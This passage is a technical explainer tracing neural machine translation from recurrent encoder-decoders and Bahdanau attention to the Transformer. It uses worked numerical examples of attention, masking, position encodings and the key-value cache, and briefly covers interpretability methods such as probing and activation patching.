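# From recurrent networks to the Transformer: why recurrence was dropped and what that changed for studying model internals

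## Recurrent translation models and the attention added to them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. These networks changed machine translation in the mid-2010s. Yang's *Attention and Transformers*, a lecture for Stanford's course on language processing, describes neural translation as marginal in research in 2014 but central in practice by 2016, the year Google Translate switched to it. By then, recurrent translators also used attention, a component that let them draw on every position of the source sentence while writing the translation. The Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, kept attention and dropped recurrence, and most large language models since then have been Transformers. Researchers dropped recurrence for practical reasons, mainly to train models faster and to handle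 distant words better. This also changed what researchers who study the inside of trained networks have to examine, because a Transformer stores and moves information differently from a recurrent network.

### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network can only calculate with numbers, so it stores a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies, adds and rescales these vectors, and each number this produces is an activation. Activations differ from sentence to sentence, while the parameters, the numbers in the matrices that the network multiplies by, stay the same after training.

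A recurrent network keeps one vector, the hidden state, and updates it at each token:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})

Here x_t is the vector of the t-th token, h_{t-1} is the state after the previous token, and f is a function with learned parameters that stay the same at every step. In the simplest version, f multiplies x_t by one matrix and h_{t-1} by another, adds the results, and maps each number in the sum into the range from 0 to 1. For "the red house", the network computes h_1 from "the" and a starting state, h_2 from "red" and h_1, and h_3 from "house" and h_2. At the end of the phrase, any information the network retains about "the" must be in h_3, which has the same number of entries as h_1.

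Training sets a translation model's parameters using pairs of source sentences and their human translations. The model gives each word of the human translation a probability, and the loss for that word is the negative logarithm of its probability. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backward from the loss through every step of the calculation. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process hundreds of thousands of times on small batches of sentence pairs.

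Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. It adds a memory cell and gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content stays in the cell, how much new content enters and how much the rest of the network receives. With these additions, information can survive a long stretch of text. So can the gradient, which in a plain recurrent network tends to shrink toward zero over many steps.

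Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler unit with only two gates. Each number in the new state is z times the old value plus (1 − z) times a newly computed candidate, where z is the update gate. If z is 0.9, the old value is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.5, the new value is 0.4, so the state hardly changes. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. In preliminary experiments, Cho and colleagues got no meaningful result from ordinary units without gates.

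### One network to read and one to write

A single recurrent network produces one output per input, which is awkward for translation, where the two sentences differ in length and in word order. Cho and colleagues therefore joined two networks into an encoder-decoder. The encoder runs through the source sentence up to an end-of-sentence symbol, and its last hidden state becomes the summary c. The decoder, a recurrent network with parameters of its own, writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it computes a new state from its previous state, the word it has just written and c, and from the new state it computes a probability for every word in the target vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation y of a source sentence x is the product of these:

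p(y | x) = p(y_1 | c) × p(y_2 | y_1, c) × p(y_3 | y_1, y_2, c) × …

At each step, a search procedure keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations and extends them. Training adjusts both networks together, and what c contains is learned only through the loss on the translated words.

Cho and colleagues used this network only to score pairs of short phrases inside an existing phrase-based system, which assembles its translations from a stored table of phrase pairs. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated whole sentences with LSTMs four layers deep, in which each layer's states are the inputs to the layer above. The decoder received each source sentence as 8,000 numbers. The model had 384 million parameters and took about ten days to train on a machine with eight graphics processors.

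Nearly every result in this literature is a BLEU score. *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002) describes the measure, which Papineni and his colleagues at IBM built as a cheap substitute for human judges. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates the proportion in the machine's output that also occur in a human reference translation. It then averages the four proportions and multiplies the average by a penalty if the output is too short. Scores range from 0 to 1, and most papers multiply them by 100.

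Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat sat on a mat". Five of its six words match, as do three of its five word pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three quadruples. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which is 0.54, or 54 points. The sentence loses almost half the points, although a reader would find little wrong with it. BLEU scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing systems on the same test set. They did this well in Papineni's trials, where their correlation with human judgments was 0.99 for Chinese-to-English translation and 0.98 for Arabic-to-English.

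Sutskever and colleagues combined five of their networks to score 34.81 BLEU on the English-to-French test set of a 2014 translation workshop, compared with 33.30 for a phrase-based system. They reported that this was the first time a purely neural translation system had beaten a phrase-based one by a sizeable margin on a large task.

### The fixed-length vector and long sentences

The summary c has the same length for every sentence. If it holds 1,000 numbers, a five-word sentence gets 200 per word and a fifty-word sentence gets 20. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested an encoder-decoder of that size on English-to-French translation. The model scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on the full test set. Moses, a standard phrase-based system, showed no such drop, scoring 32.00 and 33.30.

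The failure is clearer in individual translations than in the averages. One source sentence concerns thorny questions about licensed marijuana, and how a state can balance "adequate access" to it with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The French translation is grammatical, but translated back into English, it says that preventive questions arise about the balance of children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection company.

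Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that the vector lacks the capacity for a long and complicated sentence, so some of the content is lost to keep the rest. But an encoder with a quite different design failed on long sentences in the same way, which made them suspect the decoder as well. They had also trained the models only on sentences of up to 30 words, though they mention a similar trend with a limit of 50. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) proposed splitting a long sentence into clauses that the model can translate with confidence and translating them one by one. This improved quality on long sentences without changing the network.

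The results of Sutskever and colleagues are hard to explain by a single vector's limited capacity alone. Their LSTM also passed the whole source sentence through one vector, yet they saw no loss of quality on sentences of fewer than 35 words and only a minor loss on the longest. They attributed this to feeding in the source sentence backwards, which raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversing the source leaves the average distance between a word and its translation unchanged, but it brings the first few pairs close together, which makes it easier for the model to learn the connection between input and output.

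The reversal did not change the vector's length, so extra capacity cannot explain the 4.7-point gain. Part of the trouble with long sentences must have been that training used the available capacity poorly. But their vector was also eight times as long as that of Cho and colleagues, which may well have helped too. Stronger networks did not remove the problem either. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) compared two deep recurrent translators, one with attention and one without. The one without attention was far better than earlier encoder-decoders at nearly all lengths, but it still fell behind the one with attention on long sentences.

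### Attention, step by step

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) replaced the single vector summarizing the source sentence with one encoder vector per source word. The decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors for each word it outputs.

Bahdanau and colleagues call these vectors annotations and compute them with two recurrent networks, one reading the source sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. The annotation h_j of the j-th word is the forward network's state at that word followed by the backward network's state. Each state has 1,000 numbers, so each annotation has 2,000. Each word has its own annotation, so the representation grows with the length of the sentence, whereas a single summary vector has a fixed size.

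Before the decoder writes word i of the translation, it compares its current state s_{i-1} with every annotation and computes a score for each:

e_ij = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)

The function a is a small neural network. It multiplies the state by one learned matrix and the annotation by another, adds the results, squeezes each entry of the sum into the range from −1 to 1, and takes the dot product with a learned vector to produce a single score. A high score means that the source text around position j is relevant to the next word of the translation.

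The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A softmax turns them into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / (exp(e_i1) + exp(e_i2) + … + exp(e_iT))

where T is the number of source words. Only differences between scores matter. If one position scores 2 points more than another, its weight is about 7.4 times as large, whatever the other scores are.

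The context vector is the sum of the annotations, each multiplied by its weight:

c_i = α_i1 h_1 + α_i2 h_2 + … + α_iT h_T

The decoder uses the context vector c_i, its previous state and the previous word to compute its new state s_i and then the probabilities for the next word. Each target word has its own context vector, whereas the earlier design used the same vector c at every step.

Suppose a decoder is translating "the red house" into "la maison rouge". It has written "la", and the next word should be "maison". In this invented example, each annotation has two numbers instead of 2,000, and the scores for "the", "red" and "house" are 1, 2 and 4.

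| | the | red | house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation h_j | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Score e_ij | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| exp(e_ij) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 54.60 |
| Attention weight α_ij | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |

The three exponentials add up to 64.71, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The context vector is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.844 × (2, 2), which comes to (1.73, 1.80). It lies close to the annotation of "house", with small contributions from the other two. The decoder writes "maison" and its state changes, which changes the scores because they depend on the state, while the annotations stay the same. If the scores are now 1, 4 and 2, the weight of 0.844 moves to "red" and the context vector becomes (0.27, 1.07), from which the decoder can produce "rouge".

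No training example is labeled to show that "maison" corresponds to "house". The scoring network learns with the rest of the model, only from the loss on the translated words. This works because smooth functions compute the attention weights, so a small change in any score causes a small change in the loss, and backpropagation can run through the attention step. A mechanism that picked exactly one source word each time would have been harder to train this way. Bahdanau and colleagues cite a forerunner, a handwriting generator that Alex Graves built in 2013, whose point of attention could only move forward along the text. That would be a severe restriction in translation, where word order changes.

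Attention adds computation because the scoring network has to run once for every pair of a source word and a target word, or 1,600 times for two sentences of forty words. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this was tolerable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but warned that it might rule the method out for other tasks.

### The effect on translation quality

Bahdanau and colleagues tested the method on English-to-French translation against an encoder-decoder of the kind that Cho and colleagues had proposed. They trained both models on the same 348 million words with the same procedure, for about five days each, and used a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. They trained each model once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50.

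| Model | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all test sentences | BLEU, only sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, longer training | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

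Among the models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention scored almost nine points higher than the one without. The attention model trained on sentences of up to 30 words also beat the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. Moses scored higher than all of these models on the full test set. On sentences without unknown words, it fell slightly behind the attention model trained longest, even though Moses also used an additional 418 million words of French text.

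The attention model differs from the plain model in more than attention, since it also has a second encoder network that reads the sentence backward, plus the scoring network. The table has no entry for a model that reads in both directions but lacks attention, which would help separate the two effects. The attention model was also at a disadvantage because it is slower to train. In roughly the same number of hours, it went through 288,000 parameter updates, against 600,000 for the plain model. The backward encoder alone seems unlikely to account for the nine-point difference, but these figures don't show exactly how much attention contributed.

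Models with attention did not have the highest score that year either. A single LSTM from Sutskever and colleagues, which read the source sentences in reverse, scored 30.59 on the same test set without attention, though it had more layers and a much larger vocabulary. The case for attention in 2014 rested on comparisons between similar models with and without it, and above all on their performance on long sentences.

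Bahdanau and colleagues plotted BLEU against sentence length. Scores for the models without attention fall steeply as sentences get longer, while scores for the attention model with the 50-word limit stay level, even at 50 words and beyond. Their example translations show the same difference. One test sentence explains that an admitting privilege is a doctor's right to admit a patient to a hospital, based on the doctor's status as a health care worker there. The plain model translated it correctly up to "a medical centre" but then turned the doctor's status as a health care worker into a state of health. The attention model translated the whole sentence correctly. In a second long example, the plain model's translation strayed from the original meaning after about 30 words.

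Later measurements showed worse results on long sentences. *Modeling Source Syntax for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) tested the same kind of attention model and found that quality dropped substantially with length and was surprisingly bad beyond 50 words. It offers two explanations, that training had excluded sentences of more than 50 words and that neural translators tend to stop too early on long input. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports a similar result for a large English-to-Spanish system with attention, which was better than a phrase-based system overall but worse from 60 tokens upward. Above 80 tokens its translations were only 0.859 of the expected length, and BLEU penalises short output. However, the deep attention model of 2016 showed no loss even above 70 words. Attention seems to have removed most of the loss of quality on long sentences when their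 lengths were within the range seen in training, but not reliably beyond it.

### What the weights show

The attention weights had a second use that had little to do with BLEU. For each translated sentence they form a grid, with a row for every target word and a column for every source word, and Bahdanau and colleagues printed such grids with light squares for high weights and dark squares for low ones. For English and French most of the light squares lie along the diagonal, because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. The phrase "European Economic Area" breaks the pattern, since French puts the noun first:

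| | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| zone | | | light |
| économique | | light | |
| européenne | light | | |

(The table marks only the main alignment in each row; the original has squares in shades of grey.) The weight skips two words to "Area" when the decoder produces "zone", then moves back one word at a time. A linguist linking the words by hand would match them the same way.

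Some rows spread their weight over several words. For example, "the man" becomes "l'homme", but "the" could be translated as "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depending on the noun after it. When the decoder writes "l'", both "the" and "man" carry weight. Bahdanau and colleagues present this as an advantage of soft weights over a strict word-to-word link, which would tie "l'" to "the" alone.

Pictures like these gave attention a reputation for being interpretable. Yang's lecture lists interpretability among its benefits, on the grounds that anyone who inspects the weights can see what the decoder was focusing on. The weights need careful interpretation even in the original model, because they apply to annotations, and each annotation contains information about more than its own word. The forward half of the annotation h_j depends on all the words up to j and the backward half on all the words from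 j to the end, so together they cover the whole sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues point this out, and expect h_j to focus on the words around position j only because recurrent networks represent recent input best.

In the example of "the red house", the forward half of the annotation of "house" also carries information from "the red", so replacing "red" with "old" changes the vector at "house". A weight of 0.844 on position 3 is a weight on a vector computed from all three words, mostly but not only from "house". With "the man", the backward half of the annotation of "the" contains information about "man". The decoder could in principle pick the right article with all of its weight on "the", and the grid would not show that the noun had mattered. A grid shows which vectors went into the mixture and in what proportions. Researchers later disputed whether it also explains why the model chose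 a word.

### Ways of studying the inside of a network

Researchers study what such vectors contain, and what a network does with them, in three ways. The first is to look at the activations directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 reduced the hidden states of a small recurrent network to their main directions of variation and followed their path as the network read a sentence word by word. Sutskever and colleagues made a similar map, on which phrases with the same meaning lie close together. The second way is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations of a finished model to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a verb. If the probe predicts well, the usual conclusion, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets it out, is that the model has learned information relevant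 to that property, which leaves open whether the model uses it. The third way, which tests use, is to change an activation while the model runs and watch the output. Ablation deletes the activation, usually by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many texts. Activation patching overwrites it with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris". Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift means that this activation carries information about the landmark on which the answer depends. Zeroing the activation might have damaged the answer for an unrelated reason,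 such as the loss of the information that the text is in English. Usage of the two terms varies, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as a type of ablation.

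## Self-attention: how a layer works without recurrence

Bahdanau and colleagues used attention to connect a translation to its source sentence. Self-attention performs the same kind of operation within one sequence. A self-attention layer computes a new vector for each word from a weighted average over all the words in the sentence. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, gives the example of "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network that reads from left to right can determine which kind of bank is meant only after processing every word up to "river". A self-attention layer can do this in one step by putting a large weight on "river".

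A recurrent network computes each state h_t from the previous state h_{t-1}, so it must compute the states in order. The output of a self-attention layer at position t depends only on the vectors that enter the layer, so the outputs at all positions can be computed in parallel.

### Steps toward a translator without recurrence

Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, put self-attention inside an LSTM so that no single state has to summarize all the earlier tokens. Their network keeps two vectors for each earlier token, a hidden vector for computing attention weights and a memory vector for storing content. At each new token, it scores the earlier hidden vectors, averages each set of vectors using the resulting weights, and uses the two averages in place of the LSTM's previous hidden state and memory cell.

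With one layer, this lowered perplexity on a standard English test set from 115 to 108. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a perplexity of 108 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 108 equally likely words. But the network remained serial, because each token's scores depend on the previous token's average.

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) left recurrence out altogether in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Uszkoreit was one of the four authors, all at Google. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model compares each word of one sentence with a weighted average of the words of the other, then adds up the results. It reached 86.3 percent accuracy with 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors, while the network of Cheng and colleagues used 3.4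 million for the same accuracy. Adding self-attention within each sentence raised the model's accuracy to 86.8 percent.

This was only weak evidence that a translator could do without recurrence. The model chooses among three answers and writes no text, and Parikh and colleagues limited their conclusion about word-by-word comparison to this task. Some of its errors also show how little it used word order. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage carrying people and a dog, it inferred that horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog.

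Translation without recurrence began with convolution, which computes a new vector for each position from a fixed window of neighboring positions. A program can compute all positions at once, and each added layer widens the stretch of text that a vector covers. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) presented ByteNet, which has no attention and spaces its inputs further apart from layer to layer to cover long stretches in few layers. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, May 2017) introduced ConvS2S, which uses windows of adjacent words, so six layers with windows of five words cover 25 words. ConvS2S also has attention from every decoder layer to the source sentence, vectors that mark positions, and connections that add a layer's input to its output.

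All three additions reappear in the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a month later. The main difference from ConvS2S is that the Transformer uses self-attention instead of convolution to move information between words of the same sentence.

"Attention Is All You Need" lists its eight authors in random order, and a footnote describes what each contributed. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads and parameter-free position vectors. Niki Parmar built and tested many variants, while Llion Jones wrote the first codebase and worked on efficient inference and visualizations. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced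 that codebase with new software, which improved the results and sped up the research. NVIDIA reported that Jones, at a 2024 panel, recalled the team removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get and finding that it improved.

### One attention head

Let x_1, …, x_n be the vectors that enter the layer, one per token. An attention head multiplies each of them by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

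q_i = x_i W_Q, k_i = x_i W_K, v_i = x_i W_V

The score of position j for position i is the dot product of query q_i with key k_j, divided by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key. As in the recurrent translator, a softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights α_ij. The head's output at i is the average of the values with those weights:

z_i = α_i1 v_1 + α_i2 v_2 + … + α_in v_n

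Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions together. They stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V

QK^T is an n × n grid of dot products, and the softmax normalizes each row separately. The recurrent translator used each annotation both to compute a score and to supply content for the average. In self-attention, separate keys and values let a head match a word on one property and pass on another.

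Consider the phrase "the river bank", with the invented vectors (1, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "river" and (1, 1) for "bank". In this example, W_Q turns a vector (a, b) into (b, 2a), W_K turns it into (a + b, b), and W_V turns it into (2a, b). The query of "bank" is then (1, 2), and the head computes its output at "bank" as follows.

| | the | river | bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
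| Value | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Dot product with the query (1, 2) | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Divided by √2 | 0.71 | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| Exponential | 2.03 | 69.59 | 16.92 |
| Attention weight | 0.023 | 0.786 | 0.191 |

The output is 0.023 × (2, 0) + 0.786 × (0, 2) + 0.191 × (2, 1), or (0.43, 1.76). Most of it comes from the value of "river". The head does the same for "the" and "river", using each word's own query, and a processor can compute all three outputs at once.

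Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in each key. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product is a sum of d_k products, each with variance 1, so it has variance d_k. The original model has d_k = 64, which gives a standard deviation of 8. If one key scores 8 points more than another, its weight is almost 3,000 times as large. After division by √64 = 8, the scores differ by 1 and the weights by a factor of 2.7.

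Extreme weights make training difficult. With two keys, a weight α changes with its score at the rate α(1 − α), which is 0.20 when the scores differ by 1 but only 0.0003 when they differ by 8. In the second case, almost no gradient passes back through the softmax, so the head can hardly learn. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why plain dot products had done worse than a small scoring network, like that of Bahdanau and colleagues, for keys with many dimensions. They preferred dot products because highly optimized matrix multiplication code makes them much faster in practice.

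### Several heads side by side

A head produces one weighted average per position. If the new vector for "bank" should draw on "river" for its meaning and on "arrived" for its role in the sentence, a single head has to blend the two. The Transformer therefore runs eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. The vector at each position has 512 numbers, while each head's query, key and value vectors have 64. The layer joins the eight outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix. Because each head is small, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

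Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while keeping the amount of computation constant. On their English-to-German development set, a model with one head per layer scored 24.9 BLEU, models with eight and sixteen both scored 25.8, and a model with thirty-two scored 25.4. The decline at thirty-two may come from shorter keys, since each head then has only 16 numbers for matching words. A model with eight heads and keys of that length, but values of the usual 64 numbers, also scored lower, at 25.1. Using several heads therefore helped, but by less than one BLEU point over a single head.

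### The feed-forward network and the residual connection

Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum sets negative values to zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to 512. All positions share the same parameters, but every layer has its own. The two matrices hold about 2.1 million parameters, compared with about 1 million for the eight heads and their output matrix, so most of an encoder layer's parameters are in the part that processes each position separately.

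Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. This is called a residual connection. If the example had only one head and no output matrix, the new vector for "bank" would be (1, 1) + (0.43, 1.76) = (1.43, 2.76), before any rescaling. Because of these additions, every part of the model has to produce vectors of the same length. Researchers who analyze Transformers later named this running sum the residual stream.

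The original model rescales the result after each addition:

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Here Sublayer is either the attention or the feed-forward network. LayerNorm (layer normalization) shifts and scales a vector's entries to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. Later models often moved this step to the start of each block, a change that *Repurposing Decoder-Transformer Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) mentions. With this change, a layer computes x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)), and the sum passes from layer to layer without rescaling.

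### Marking word order

A recurrent network needs no extra information about word order because it reads the words in order, but the attention formula does not depend on a word's position. If "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog", the vector for "dog" is compared with the same three keys, and the weighted average of the values is the same. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) notes that without position information the model would treat a sequence as a "bag of words".

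The Transformer therefore adds a vector for the position to each word vector at the bottom of the encoder and the decoder. Its entries come in pairs, a sine and a cosine:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

The first pair repeats about every 6 positions and the last about every 60,000, with the others in between. Fast pairs distinguish neighbors, and slow ones distinguish distant parts of a text. Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines because they expected them to make it easy to learn attention by relative position, such as attention to the previous word. If w is the frequency of a pair and k a fixed distance, then

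sin(w(pos + k)) = cos(wk) × sin(w pos) + sin(wk) × cos(w pos)

and a similar formula holds for the cosine. The multipliers cos(wk) and sin(wk) depend on the distance but not on the position, so one learned matrix can shift every position by k.

Learned position vectors performed almost as well as the sines and cosines, scoring 25.7 BLEU compared with 25.8. Vaswani and colleagues kept the formula because it might also work on sentences longer than any in training, whereas learned vectors exist only up to a fixed maximum length.

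Convolutional translation models depend much less on position vectors. When Gehring and colleagues removed them from the encoder and decoder of ConvS2S, its score fell by only 0.5 BLEU, because a convolution uses different parameters for the left and right neighbors in its window, so its output already depends on their order.

### Three uses of attention, and the mask

The original Transformer is still an encoder-decoder, with six layers in each half. An encoder layer has one attention step and a feed-forward network, and a decoder layer has two attention steps and a feed-forward network. All the attention steps use the same formula, but their inputs differ:

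| Attention step | Queries from | Keys and values from | Visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | source sentence | source sentence | all |
| Decoder self-attention | translation so far | translation so far | current and earlier |
| Encoder-decoder attention | translation so far | encoder's output | all of the source |

Encoder-decoder attention, now usually called cross-attention, serves the same purpose as attention in the recurrent translation models. Phuong and Hutter describe the Transformer's three kinds of attention as one procedure that takes two sequences, one supplying the queries and the other supplying the keys and values. In self-attention, the same sequence is used for both.

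In training, the decoder receives the whole human translation at once, shifted by one position, and has to predict each word from the ones before it. If self-attention could use later positions, the decoder could copy the next word instead of predicting it. A mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later positions get a weight of 0, and the remaining weights still sum to 1.

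In the example of "the river bank", the mask changes the weights for the first two words:

| Position | Weights without the mask (the, river, bank) | Weights with the mask (the, river, bank) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.045, 0.768, 0.187 | 1, 0, 0 |
| river | 0.108, 0.446, 0.446 | 0.196, 0.804, 0 |
| bank | 0.023, 0.786, 0.191 | 0.023, 0.786, 0.191 |

When "bank" comes last, masking does not change its weights. In "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", a masked layer could not use "river" to compute the vector for "bank", because "river" comes later. Only the vectors for "river" and any words after it could combine the two. An encoder does not have this limit, which is an advantage when the whole input is available from the start.

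### Models with only a decoder

Liu, Saleh and colleagues dropped the encoder in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018). The task was to write the opening of a Wikipedia article from its title and a collection of web pages. They joined the source text, a separator token and the article into one sequence, and trained a decoder to predict each token from the ones before it. Cross-attention became unnecessary because the source text was now the earlier part of the same sequence. The change removed almost half the parameters. It let the model learn from the source text as well as the article, since it had to predict both.

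The main gain was that the model could handle longer text. The encoder-decoder did best with inputs of 500 to 1,000 tokens and failed to learn at 2,000, while the decoder-only model kept improving up to 4,000, where it ran out of memory. With these longer inputs, the decoder-only model predicted the test articles better. However, it scored 33.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, slightly below the encoder-decoder's 34.2.

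Decoder-only models nevertheless became the standard. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that "LLM" has mainly meant a decoder-only model since ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that this shift happened without a rigorous comparison of the two designs. They trained both at sizes from about 150 million to about 8 billion parameters. Decoder-only models used computation more efficiently in the first stage of training. After further training on instructions, the encoder-decoders did as well or better on various tasks and ran more efficiently. This suggests that encoder-decoders can still compete, at least at sizes far below the largest current models.

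### Generating text with the key-value cache

The Transformer removed recurrence from the calculation within a layer, but it still generates output one token at a time. In training, the model can process all the tokens together because they are known in advance. When generating, it has to produce each token before it can use that token as input, so the decoder runs again for every new token. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for future research.

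A naive implementation would process the whole text again on each run. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that means 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 passes of a token through the layers. The mask makes most of this work unnecessary. As Phuong and Hutter point out, the outputs of masked attention up to position t depend only on the inputs up to position t. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so the same is true of a whole layer and any stack of layers. Adding a token at the end therefore can't change any earlier vector or the keys and values computed from it.

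This depends on the mask. In the example, when "bank" is added to "the river", the masked weights for "river" remain 0.196 and 0.804. Without the mask, they would change to 0.108, 0.446 and 0.446. The output at "river" would then change too, and the next layer would need new keys and values for it.

A program can therefore compute each key and value once and store it in a key-value cache. For a new token, each head computes one query, one key and one value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys. The 1,000-token text now takes 1,000 passes instead of 500,500. The program doesn't need to store queries, because each query is used only to compute the output at its own position. Gehring and colleagues used a similar shortcut in ConvS2S, copying activations that had not changed since the previous step.

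The cache replaces the hidden state as what the model carries from one token to the next. The two differ most in size. The recurrent translator of Sutskever and colleagues passed on 8,000 numbers regardless of sentence length. In the original Transformer's decoder, eight heads in each of six layers store 64 numbers for the key and 64 for the value of every token, or 6,144 numbers per token. Two tokens therefore take up more than 8,000 numbers, and 1,000 tokens about 6.1 million. The work per token also grows, because the model compares each new query with every stored key. The cache resembles the growing memory of Cheng and colleagues, which holds a pair of vectors for every earlier token, but the Transformer stores a pair for each head in each layer.

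A recurrent network has to overwrite parts of its hidden state to make room for new tokens. The cache keeps a separate entry for every token and never changes it, so the first token's key and value are still available when the model processes the thousandth. In the first layer, an entry depends only on its own token and position. From the second layer on, the keys and values are computed from vectors that already mix in earlier tokens, so the entry for "bank" may contain a lot of information about an earlier "river".

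## The first reason: training on all positions at once

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrence on the total work in a layer, the number of sequential steps, and the distance a signal travels between two words. The first two concern training speed. A recurrent layer needs n sequential steps for a sentence of n tokens, and extra processors don't seem able to reduce that number. Graphics processors and TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, do thousands of calculations at once, so they "excel at parallel and not sequential processing", as Uszkoreit puts it. A self-attention layer needs the same number of sequential steps however long the sentence is, so it should train faster on this hardware. Uszkoreit put the gain at up to an order of magnitude.

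Vaswani and colleagues wrote that recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples". The limit applies only within each example, so a recurrent network can still process many sentences side by side. Their batches held about 25,000 source tokens, which is 500 sentences of 50 tokens, and a recurrent translator can advance all 500 by one token at each step. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the same batch holds only 12, and the processor has far less to do at each step. Vaswani and colleagues therefore called the problem critical for long sequences, where memory limits the size of the batch. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, add that large batches also mean fewer parameter updates in a given time and can make the trained network worse on new data.

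### Counting operations

For each type of layer, Vaswani and colleagues give the number of sequential steps, which they call sequential operations, and the total work, where n is the number of tokens and d the number of entries in each vector. With d = 512, as in the original base model, the totals are:

| Layer | Sequential operations | Total work | n = 50 | n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | constant | n²d | 1.3 million | 2.15 billion |
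| Recurrent | n | nd² | 13.1 million | 0.54 billion |

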